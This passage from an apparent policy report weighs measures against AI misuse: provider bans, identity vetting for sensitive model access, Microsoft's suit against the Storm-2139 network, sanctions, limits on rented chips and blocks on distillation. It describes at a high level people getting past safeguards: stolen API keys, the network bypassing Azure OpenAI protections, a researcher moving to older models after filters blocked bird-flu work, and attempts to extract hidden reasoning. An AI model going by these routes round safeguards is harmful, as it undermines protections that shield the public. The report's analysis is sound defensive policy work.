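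A banned misuser may also already be using other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. Anthropic found that a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies and a third model to make pictures. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio's 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and the apps told users that everyone on them was human. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies and with Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the apps. Sharing helps most in cases like this, because a ban by one company would have left the studio with its other two models and all of its customers.

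### Crimes on someone else's account

Account bans are least effective against people who never open an account. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist searched for API keys that companies had left exposed. These are long passwords that let software use a customer's account, so the owner pays for the thief's use. By switching between stolen keys, the activist blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

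The attacks lasted a month. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. Working alone, the activist then combined the stolen data with earlier leaks of data such as health identifiers, and published a search service on the dark web where anyone could look up people affiliated with a particular political movement. The provider's logs would have recorded the attack but linked it to the wrong customer, and closing that customer's account would have punished another victim.

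The ShinyHunters affiliates also stole AI keys from the companies they broke into, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says thieves took all of these keys from its customers' systems, not its own.

Other criminals steal accounts to sell them. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. A useful side effect is that a banned misuser who tries to regain access through the black market may get a worse model and have their passwords stolen.

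A ban also can't undo finished work. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group had managed only one test firing, which seems to have failed, but it had already built a set of simulation tools that ran offline without Claude. Once a hosted model has written the program they wanted, misusers can escape supervision without downloading an open-weight model.

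### Checking who the user is

A filter has to infer a user's purpose from the request, so it will sometimes refuse honest people and sometimes help a criminal with a good cover story. Hosted models, for example, wouldn't help Hugging Face investigate a break-in. Providers have therefore begun to check the user as well. Digital Today reported that in April 2026 OpenAI moved from limiting what its models would do in cybersecurity towards verifying who could use the most sensitive functions. Security companies had complained that earlier models refused legitimate work.

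By late November 2026 OpenAI had three levels of access for cybersecurity, under the name Daybreak.

| Level | Who can have it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Normal safeguards, with help for tasks such as reviewing and repairing code |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to specialised cybersecurity models |

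Applicants may have to describe their work and prove who they are, and paying more doesn't guarantee approval. They can test only systems they own or have permission to test, and can't resell the access or build it into a product for customers. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. Some safeguards remain even at the highest level of access.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos, and they apply through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Vetted security teams can also get reduced safeguards on less capable Claude models. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic also asks some ordinary users for a government identity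 document and a live selfie before it unlocks certain features.

The strongest reason for such checks comes from biology. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and a program for improving them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and antidepressants. Someone could have used the same tools to design a paralysing agent. Anthropic's filter let most of the work through, as intended, because it targets known biological weapons and the researcher was studying new compounds. No filter can determine a person's intentions from a technical question that has both medical and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. The company has a commercial interest in customers who identify themselves and sign contracts, but the argument still seems right.

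Withholding the best models can also limit what an unvetted person achieves. Over several weeks, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on the newer models blocked this subject, so the researcher had to use two older, weaker ones. Anthropic judged that these models mostly provided clerical help. Only one of the misuse cases it published, a distillation campaign, involved its Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging, though the company can report only what it detected, and misusers did a lot of damage with weaker models.

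Criminals have already targeted identity checks. One Russian-speaking group lured people to imitation websites, where they completed a real identity check for another service without realising that the group would take over the verified session. The same group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. An identity check proves only that a real person was present at the time. OpenAI therefore also considers whether individual applicants use physical security keys, which are much harder to steal remotely than passwords. It also accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from pre-approved internet addresses.

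Vetting also requires records, and Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. Some business customers have arrangements under which the provider stores nothing, and the banned biology platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners with these arrangements. Vetted security customers who already have such an arrangement can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic finishes a system that runs the safety checks on the customer's own infrastructure. These customers have good reasons for secrecy, since their conversations may describe unfixed flaws, and they are less likely than an anonymous reseller to abuse it.

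These systems leave out some honest people. An independent security researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue but not for Red, however skilled they are. A biologist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve can't apply at all. Anthropic describes the people in its biology cases as working scientists and doesn't claim they intended harm. It banned the venom researcher for evading its location limits, a rule that is much easier to apply than one based on intent. Researchers who are shut out can turn to open-weight models, so a provider should make its vetted programmes easy for legitimate applicants to join.

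### Microsoft sues Storm-2139

A civil suit can reach beyond the provider's own service. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of breaking into customers' accounts with Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, and bypassing its safeguards. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, who wrote the tools, providers, who adapted and sold them, and users, who made images, many of them sexual pictures of celebrities. The network broke into the accounts with passwords and keys that customers had exposed publicly.

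The suit was based on violations of US law and Microsoft's terms of use. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint*, the company says it is acting to protect itself, its customers and the public. Microsoft filed the case under seal, which kept it secret until the court opened the file in mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use of Its Generative AI Services*. The court's temporary restraining order and later preliminary injunction let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on. The secrecy was important because the defendants could have moved the site if they had known about the suit earlier.

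Members of the network then started to turn on one another. They guessed online at the identities of the unnamed defendants, and one poster joked that a member had leaked his own first name on two programming sites. Suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers blaming others. The sender of one message claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users, but nobody has confirmed the figure and the sender had a reason to exaggerate. Others published the lawyers' names, photographs and personal details.

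In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer members of the network to the police in several countries. In about two months, the suit had deprived the network of a website and some of its anonymity, but the court had not yet ruled on whether the accusations were true.

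Microsoft claims the reaction demonstrates a "powerful deterrent impact". The messages show that some people were frightened, but Microsoft selected the messages, and anyone who just moved to another website would have had no reason to write to its lawyers. Microsoft gives no figures for how many of the network's customers stopped, and says that no disruption is complete in one day.

Customers who lost their stolen access could switch to open image models like those on Civitai, but some may not have bothered. They had been paying for a hosted model when free ones existed, which suggests that they valued convenience or quality, and a local model might have offered less of both.

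An open-weight developer would struggle to bring a similar case. Microsoft could sue because the defendants had entered its systems and used its customers' accounts. Someone who makes the same picture with a downloaded model has not entered anyone's system, so the developer can rely only on its licence. The woman in the picture may have a better claim, but she has to find the person who made it, pay for a lawyer and risk attracting more attention. Members of Storm-2139 harassed Microsoft's lawyers, and an individual would have much less protection. When people misuse downloaded models, civil suits probably work best against businesses that sell an abusive service to many customers, with a regulator, a charity or a group of victims sharing the cost.

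### Arrest, and what might deter people

Prosecution is the strongest penalty and the hardest to carry out. Anthropic and OpenAI can give the police evidence, but someone has to connect the account to a person and find that person in a country willing to act. American police can arrest a suspect in Illinois much more easily than one in Iran. An extortionist who knows this can reasonably assume that a ban is the worst thing likely to happen.

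The size of a penalty matters less if people don't expect to receive it. Suppose an offender has a 1% chance of spending five years in prison. The expected punishment is 0.05 years, and doubling either the chance or the sentence raises it to 0.1, but doubling the chance should deter more people. Someone who is sure that the police won't find them ignores the sentence however long it is, and the difference between five years and ten is remote to a person who wants money this week. More arrests also stop more offenders directly, whereas a longer sentence still leaves 99% of them free.

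Storm-2139 is only one case, but it fits this argument. The network's members began to accuse one another after Microsoft seized a website and published a complaint against people it couldn't yet name. No judge had punished anyone, so the prospect of being identified seems to be what worried them.

Unlike a prison sentence, a ban can be fast and fairly likely, but it is too mild to deter a determined person. An extortionist won't give up a large income just to avoid opening another account. A closed account and a warning may be enough to stop a curious teenager or a bored office worker. Linking bans to a real identity would make them harder to evade, because a new passport is much harder to get than a new email address. But checking everyone's identity would burden millions of harmless users, which is a good reason to require checks only for the most dangerous functions.

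AI may also make some criminals easier to catch, because it lets people with modest skills attempt serious crimes without necessarily knowing how to hide. One ShinyHunters affiliate, who sold stolen payment cards through a website whose address imitated that of the French national police, exposed the location of a server and the passwords to several tools. Another suspected affiliate claimed that two of the companies he extorted had paid him $2,000 and $5,000 through programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws. The people who run such programmes usually need to know whom they are paying. Anthropic passed information on the group to government authorities.

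Police have limited time, so they should first pursue people who supply many others. In Storm-2139, arresting one provider could have cut off all of that provider's customers. The same applies to open-weight models. Someone who runs such a model on a server and sells access needs a website, customers and a way to take payment. Police can trace all three, and a court can order the site seized. Someone who uses the model alone at home and shares the results with nobody needs none of these, and may never come to anyone's attention.

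## Sanctions and limits on chips and model outputs

A government can use sanctions to cut off things a person or company needs, even when its police cannot reach them. Sanctions require neither a trial nor help from the target's home country, so they are among the few measures the United States can take alone against a developer such as Moonshot or Z.ai.

### Money, goods and inputs

An asset freeze works through banks. Once the US Treasury names a person or company, Americans may no longer do business with them or release any of their property. Many foreign banks also turn them away to avoid trouble with the Treasury. The US Commerce Department's Entity List is narrower. It doesn't freeze money, but companies need a licence to export US-controlled goods to the foreign organisations on it. Other measures restrict a single input, such as time on rented chips or the answers of a stronger model,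 wherever the developer gets it.

| Measure | What the target loses | How it might cope |
|---|---|---|
| Asset freeze | Property under US control, and business with Americans and many banks | A new company name, cash or cryptocurrency |
| Entity List | US-controlled goods, unless the seller gets a licence | Domestic goods, smuggling or rented computing |
| Limits on rented computing | Large amounts of time on advanced US chips abroad | Chinese chips, or rentals below the limit |
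| Blocks on distillation | Answers from stronger hosted models | New accounts, or another company's model |

Only the asset freeze is much use against misusers. The other measures cut off things that a scammer or a maker of deepfakes hardly needs, since a trained model runs on an ordinary computer or a small rented one.

Asset freezes work best against businesses. The owner of a scam compound has to move large sums through banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, and probably wants to spend some of the money abroad. An influence-for-hire firm needs clients who can pay it legally. Both can lose a lot even if no one is arrested. A freeze works less well against the man who demanded Bitcoin from hospitals, because the Treasury has to know who he is before it can name him, and he can receive the next payment at a new address.

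A propaganda office paid by an intelligence service is a borderline case. The service can pay the staff in cash at home, so an asset freeze takes little from them, though it may still frighten off foreigners who rent servers or register websites for them. The people behind any of these businesses can also reopen under a new name, so the old company's disappearance isn't evidence that they have stopped. A lasting fall in the number of victims, or former staff moving to honest work, would be better evidence.

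### Z.ai on the Entity List

Z.ai is the best test of the Entity List on an open-weight developer. The Commerce Department listed the company, then called Zhipu, and its subsidiaries in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, according to *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion article in Hindustan Times. Zhipu disputed the facts behind the decision.

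Six months later, Z.ai published GLM-4.5, an open model that the company said could run on eight of Nvidia's H20 chips, as Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements* reports. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with US export limits on China. In 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, each of which was for a time the strongest open model at hacking. It released GLM-5.4 in late November.

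The listing couldn't cut off Z.ai's funding. Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese state funds had put $1.5 billion into the company by the time GLM-4.5 appeared. The listing also didn't stop people outside China from using the models, because the Entity List restricts what Americans send to Z.ai, not what they download from it. The company had been on the list for 18 months when Hugging Face, an American company, used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

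The Hindustan Times article goes too far in concluding that export restrictions are counterproductive. Z.ai succeeded while it was on the list, but nobody knows what it would have published with unlimited American chips. The fact that its model can run on eight H20s is also weak evidence of how many chips the company needed for training. A chip shortage did hurt other Chinese developers that summer. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* quotes Moonshot's apology for Kimi K2's slowness and mentions a report that DeepSeek had delayed a launch to avoid similar trouble. But that shortage came from the general limits on selling chips to China, so it isn't evidence about the list.

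The listing apparently had very little effect on Z.ai's release decisions. The company kept publishing, and it had been on the list for 19 months when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026. The US government's stated reason for listing it had nothing to do with how it releases models, so even a longer delay would not have addressed the accusation.

### Threats against DeepSeek and Moonshot

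A threat can in principle do more than a penalty, because the target still has something to lose. DeepSeek has been under threat of blacklisting for some time. In 2025 a US interagency committee approved adding it to the Entity List, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The administration then held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services.

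DeepSeek could have done little in response to this threat. The committee's approval became public only in June 2026, and the company stayed off the list because of the state of relations between two governments. Nothing in the reported reasoning suggests that filtering dangerous biology out of its training data would have made a listing less likely.

In late July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios publicly accused the company of building an internal platform to copy American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table." Uren thought it almost certain that some Chinese companies would be listed. Moonshot published the weights despite the threats.

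The officials had complained about how Moonshot trained the model and hadn't asked it to keep the weights private, so this may look more defiant than it was. Moonshot could have satisfied them only by proving that it had stopped copying, which seems hard for an outsider to check.

The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had. BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies* dates the order to 24 July 2026, though the department didn't make it public until October. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. It doesn't apply to the Defense Department, part of which had blocked DeepSeek in January 2025. Agencies had 60 days to ask for exceptions, and Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* says the government's cybersecurity agency reviews the requests.

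Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own servers, which are in China, where the authorities have wide powers to inspect a company's data. Those reasons don't apply to a copy of the weights on an agency's own machine. The department also warned that the models themselves might contain malware. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, the evidence it offered was research that had found security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is a different piece of software. The government may have better evidence that it can't publish.

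The ban makes more sense as a way for a customer to protect itself than as a way to pressure DeepSeek. DeepSeek can't apply for an exception, and it couldn't have changed its behaviour in response to the order during the nearly three months that the order was unpublished.

### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this to an October 2023 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but BIS didn't specify whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers.

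The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and closes most of this route. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world and covers chips already installed, so an operator needs permission before taking on a large Chinese customer. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep them, according to guidance that VOA describes.

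The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which means about 16,000 units per chip.

A rough calculation shows what this allows. Training takes about six operations for each weight the model uses on each token of text. Suppose a flagship model uses 50 billion of its weights at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens. It then needs

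6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them would take about 350 days to train a flagship model. These numbers are illustrative, since developers don't publish all of theirs. The same chips could train the small models from O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment in less than a day. So the limit is a serious obstacle for a company training a flagship model, but it doesn't hinder a volunteer who wants to remove a model's safeguards.

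A company might try to stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips from each of several data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule counts data centres together if they are linked, meaning that they share work on the same job. Unlinked sites can't easily train one large model together, but each can run a finished model for customers, so the rule should restrict training more than everyday use.

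It is also harder than before for a restricted company to use another company as a front. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule covers customers who train or provide models on behalf of a restricted company. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, its supplier has to assume that they include a restricted company.

The rule may not survive in this form. BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations, and it had backed a bill in Congress to give it authority over such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises the question of whether BIS can now claim that authority without the new law. BIS also said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council,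 which the law firm takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. A data centre that expects a court or the next administration to overturn the rule might keep its Chinese customers waiting instead of dropping them.

### Blocking distillation

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, needs far less hardware than training a flagship model. Answers that show step-by-step reasoning are especially useful for this, so companies hide much of that reasoning. VOA reports that OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract this hidden reasoning and had linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Providers also look for and ban groups of accounts that ask an unusual number of similar questions.

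In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped several such campaigns. It suspected nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude of serving this purpose and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai as possibly involved, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting. The companies denied the accusations or didn't comment. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, the answers would total about 200 billion tokens, over a third of the text used to train each small model in the filtering experiment. That would be a very large amount of data for the later stages of training. But the count is Anthropic's own, and a suspicious pattern of questions doesn't prove what someone did with the answers.

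Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. This is a narrower claim than saying Moonshot never distilled anything, and it has some support from people with no reason to favor the company. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that K3's performance can't "be explained away by distillation", and the researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate distillation's importance. Ball's view is especially credible because OpenAI would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

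There is a good safety argument for these countermeasures, whatever their commercial value. A company gains less from keeping a dangerous model closed if others can extract its dangerous capabilities by asking it questions.

The weakness is again displacement, as developers can switch to other models. According to GSMinfo, Moonshot began to use models from Google and Meta as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. Meta also publishes the weights of Muse Spark Open, so developers can run it on their own machines and query it without limit.

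### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The clearest sign that any of these measures work comes from a Reuters article, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times on 26 November 2026. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, that month but hadn't done so. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing abroad. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so at the old pace Kimi K4 would have been due around January 2027. GSMinfo reports that it may now come out in mid-2027.

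All of this comes from anonymous sources. Two of them confirmed that GLM-5.5 was late, but only one attributed the delay to better defences against distillation, and only in part. Staff at a company that has missed a deadline might prefer to blame the US government or Anthropic rather than their own mistakes. Large training runs also go wrong for ordinary reasons. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model because it couldn't train the model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, as Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports.

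The computing rule can't have caused Z.ai to miss its November target, because it had been in force for only a week. Before the rule, the company still hoped to finish by the end of the year. The delay to date is therefore about a month, and distillation defences may partly explain it. The longer delays, into 2027, are predictions about the effects of the rule, whose main deadline hadn't yet arrived.

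Some early signs make the predictions plausible. GSMinfo relays reports that Nvidia told its partners to stop delivering servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for computing in Indonesia. Moonshot is now looking for chips to rent in Europe. Renting American chips there won't help it much unless BIS grants a licence, because the rule applies worldwide.

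Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation and cutting off rented computing should affect different work. Blocking distillation affects post-training, in which developers refine an existing model, so it should slow the smaller releases between flagships. Losing rented computing affects pretraining, which flagships need most. Z.ai's releases in November didn't fit this pattern. The company released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights, but its flagship was late. Chan's distinction is still sensible, since one month at one company doesn't refute it, particularly as a flagship needs post-training too.

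Companies also differ in what they stand to lose. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been adapting their work to Huawei's chips. Z.ai has had nearly two years on the Entity List to adapt. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to grow for a while and the Chinese industry to become harder to sanction. Earlier US restrictions on Chinese technology companies had similar effects. According to TechRadar, the phone maker ZTE almost went bankrupt, while Huawei lost access to Android and wrote its own operating system.

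### Whether a late model is a safer one

A delay gives defenders time even if the developer is forced into it, but only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. Meta published its strongest open model in October and faces none of these restrictions. If Meta's next Muse model is as good as K4 would have been, the public gets the same dangerous abilities anyway, and Moonshot's delay achieves little besides losing it customers.

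A late model may also be released just as carelessly. Moonshot could publish K4 in July 2027 with safeguards as weak as K3's and no more notice to testers. It might even take less care, because worst-case tests like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss use a lot of computing power, and a company short of chips will probably use the ones it has to improve the model. A company that is already six months late also has a strong reason not to delay further for safety.

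Limits on chips may also encourage open release. The Mint article argues that this is one reason Chinese developers publish their weights. If DeepSeek can't get enough Nvidia chips to serve its users, American companies with the chips can download the model and serve them instead. The new rule probably strengthens this incentive. Moonshot can no longer freely rent thousands of chips in Malaysia to run a hosted model for foreign customers. But if it publishes the weights, a Malaysian company can presumably run the model for its own customers, because Moonshot isn't getting the computing power. A measure meant to weaken Chinese developers could therefore discourage them from keeping a model closed, which is the choice someone worried about misuse would want them to make.

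This wouldn't apply if China decided to restrict publication itself, and the shortage is only one of several reasons for openness. Still, anyone designing chip limits to reduce the spread of dangerous models should take the effect into account.

### Demands, credibility and relief

To change a developer's behaviour, a sanction has to make the cautious choice the better one. Suppose that complying with a demand, such as delaying a release for outside tests, costs a developer C. The sanction would cost it L. The developer thinks it will face the sanction with probability p if it refuses and with probability q if it complies. It should comply only if

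C < L × (p − q).

So if a developer expects to be sanctioned whatever it does, no sanction, however severe, gives it a reason to comply. For example, let C be 10 and L be 100, and suppose the developer thinks the chance of a sanction is 60% if it refuses and 55% if it complies. Complying then reduces its expected loss from sanctions by only 5, which is less than C, so it refuses. Doubling the penalty would raise that reduction to 10, leaving the developer indifferent. With the original penalty, convincing the developer that compliance cuts the risk to 20% would raise the reduction to 40.

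The US measures do badly on this test because the developers have little reason to think that safer releases would lower q. The government listed Zhipu for allegedly helping the military, threatened Moonshot over copying and banned DeepSeek from agencies over data security. Under the computing rule, whether a data centre needs a licence depends on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it wants. None of these stated grounds concerns whether a developer builds safeguards into published weights, gives testers early access or delays a dangerous model.

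Credibility is also a problem, partly because the DeepSeek listing never happened. In addition, BIS now says that renting computing to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although companies had read its earlier advice as permission. A developer that follows today's rules may reasonably wonder whether Washington will later accuse it of breaking them. That doubt also raises q.

The nearest thing to a conditional offer was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes its aim as giving access to chips and advanced American models to countries and companies willing to accept certain safety and security measures. BIS never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally abolished it, including its control on model weights. A year after that offer, BIS's *Revision to License Review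 Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences for certain chips to China would be refused with case-by-case review. One condition is that the recipient screens its customers so that forbidden companies can't use the chips remotely. A buyer can benefit from meeting a condition like this, but the condition protects the chips, and a developer that meets it can still publish whatever it likes.

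The new computing rule allows a better approach because BIS decides on licences case by case. BIS could offer to approve a large rental of computing power for Moonshot if the company gave outside testers the model a month before publication and agreed on a test result that would stop the release. UK AISI already tests Chinese open models and might be a more acceptable tester than an American agency.

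There are serious objections to this offer. The Chinese government might forbid Moonshot to accept American conditions. Officials in Washington might ask why they should help a Chinese company train a better model, which a computing licence would do. The offer would also have to last, because Moonshot would be unwise to rely on a licence that Washington could cancel in the next trade dispute.

### Whose interests the measures serve

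Just Security's commentary says the United States should "degrade" China's AI developers, and calls this the most durable way to reduce the risks of their models while keeping America ahead. It lists the displacement of American open-source developers by Chinese models as one of the harms. Critics who think these measures are mainly about business can therefore quote the measures' own supporters. Uren cites an Axios source close to the administration, who says leading AI companies or their allies lobby the administration every three to five months to ban open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI lose money when customers switch to a cheap Chinese model, and they are also the main source of the claims about distillation.

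But the commercial explanation is incomplete. The computing rule costs Nvidia and other American suppliers a large market, and the administration put off listing DeepSeek even though DeepSeek's rivals would have welcomed the listing. BIS says it fears that China's military and intelligence services will use models trained on American chips, for instance to develop weapons or break into networks. People with no financial stake in American AI companies can share this fear, and it would also justify treating a Chinese company differently from an American one that publishes the same model.

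A policy on open release would apply the same standard to Meta and Moonshot and reward whichever was more careful. These measures let Meta train and publish freely, while Z.ai got nothing for delaying GLM-5.3, so they should not be called a policy on open release. BIS already distinguishes between uses, exempting systems that recommend products and videos because it doesn't think they pose the same threat. It could also distinguish between careful and careless developers.

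These mixed motives make persuasion harder. When TechRadar's sources asked China's foreign ministry about the DeepSeek ban, a spokeswoman objected to the "over-generalization of national security". Engineers at Moonshot or Z.ai may agree with her, which would be more worrying than an expected objection from a government official. Someone inside such a company who wants to hold back a dangerous model has to convince colleagues that the danger is real. If the loudest warnings come from American rivals and from officials who want the company to fall behind, those colleagues can easily dismiss a sound argument for delay as another attempt to slow them down.

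## State rules on publishing weights

The United States sanctioned Chinese developers for reasons that had little to do with how carefully they release their models. A government can instead regulate publication itself. It can require steps before release, such as running safety tests and filing the results, or forbid release without a licence. It can also let anyone publish and make the publisher pay if the model causes harm.

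Governments can enforce both pre-release duties and licensing on companies with an office, staff or customers in their jurisdiction. A duty to test is easier for officials to enforce, because they only have to check that the developer did the tests, but a developer can meet it and still publish a model with alarming test results. Licensing lets officials stop the release, but they have to judge how dangerous the model is, often with less expertise than the people who built it. Neither does much about a volunteer who strips the safeguards from a model under a pseudonym, because he won't comply with either requirement.

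Liability lets the developer decide whether to publish, and it suits the companies whose open letter in July asked for protections tied to demonstrated harm. But the victim of a cyberattack would have to show that the attacker used that developer's model, and the developer has no logs if the model ran on the attacker's own computer. If a model contributed to $1 billion of damage and the victims had a 2% chance of proving it, a large company would expect to pay $20 million, and publishing might well be worth that. A start-up with $50 million would expect to lose only $1 million, since it can't pay more than it has.

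### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. The ministries would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the draft by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. China has used the catalogue in trade disputes before. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times.

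For large models, the licence would cover the weights, the source code, the architecture and the methods for training and running the model efficiently. A model falls under the rule if it meets any one of three criteria:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten when the developer exports it.

The last of these is very loose. According to ChinaTalk, the ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised skill, the number of requests users send, safety, training efficiency "or others", and the ministries don't say whose ranking counts. A mediocre model could therefore qualify by being efficient to train and popular.

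The first criterion uses the same number of operations as President Biden's 2023 order, the American export rule of January 2025 and California's law on frontier models, SB 53. ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October was estimated to have reached that number, and that the largest training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. A law that relied on this number alone would not cover Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish some of the most capable open models in the world.

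One reason is that many Chinese developers build models that use only a small part of their weights at a time. ZDNet Korea's *AI가 제안서부터 재무보고서까지 뚝딱…중국 GLM-5 충격* gives the figures for Z.ai's GLM-5, which has 744 billion weights, uses 40 billion of them for each token and learned from 28.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight used and token, its training took about

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2.85 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations,

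or 7% of the limit. If GLM-5 had used all its weights on every token, the same text would have required about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations and put it over.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.4

The criterion of 2 trillion weights fills part of this gap. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models that meet it: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, which would also meet it.

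| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | Below | Probably well below |
| 2 trillion weights | Above, with 2.8 trillion | Below, with about 750 billion |
| Global top ten | Yes, on at least one ranking | Likely, depending on the ranking |
| Weights already public | Yes | No |

Kimi K3 took first place on a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day of its release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), so it would meet two of the three criteria. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, and Moonshot published K3's weights in July, so K3 would not need a licence and the rule would first affect its successor.

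GLM-5.4 shows how a developer can stay below a size limit without trying to evade it. Z.ai announced the model on 23 November. It runs 28 of its layers twice, which deepens the computation without adding weights, as Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) explains. Z.ai claims that it performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion weights, but Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* points out that the company had published no benchmark results to support this. If the claim is even roughly true, a model with little more than a third of the permitted weights can match models over the limit.

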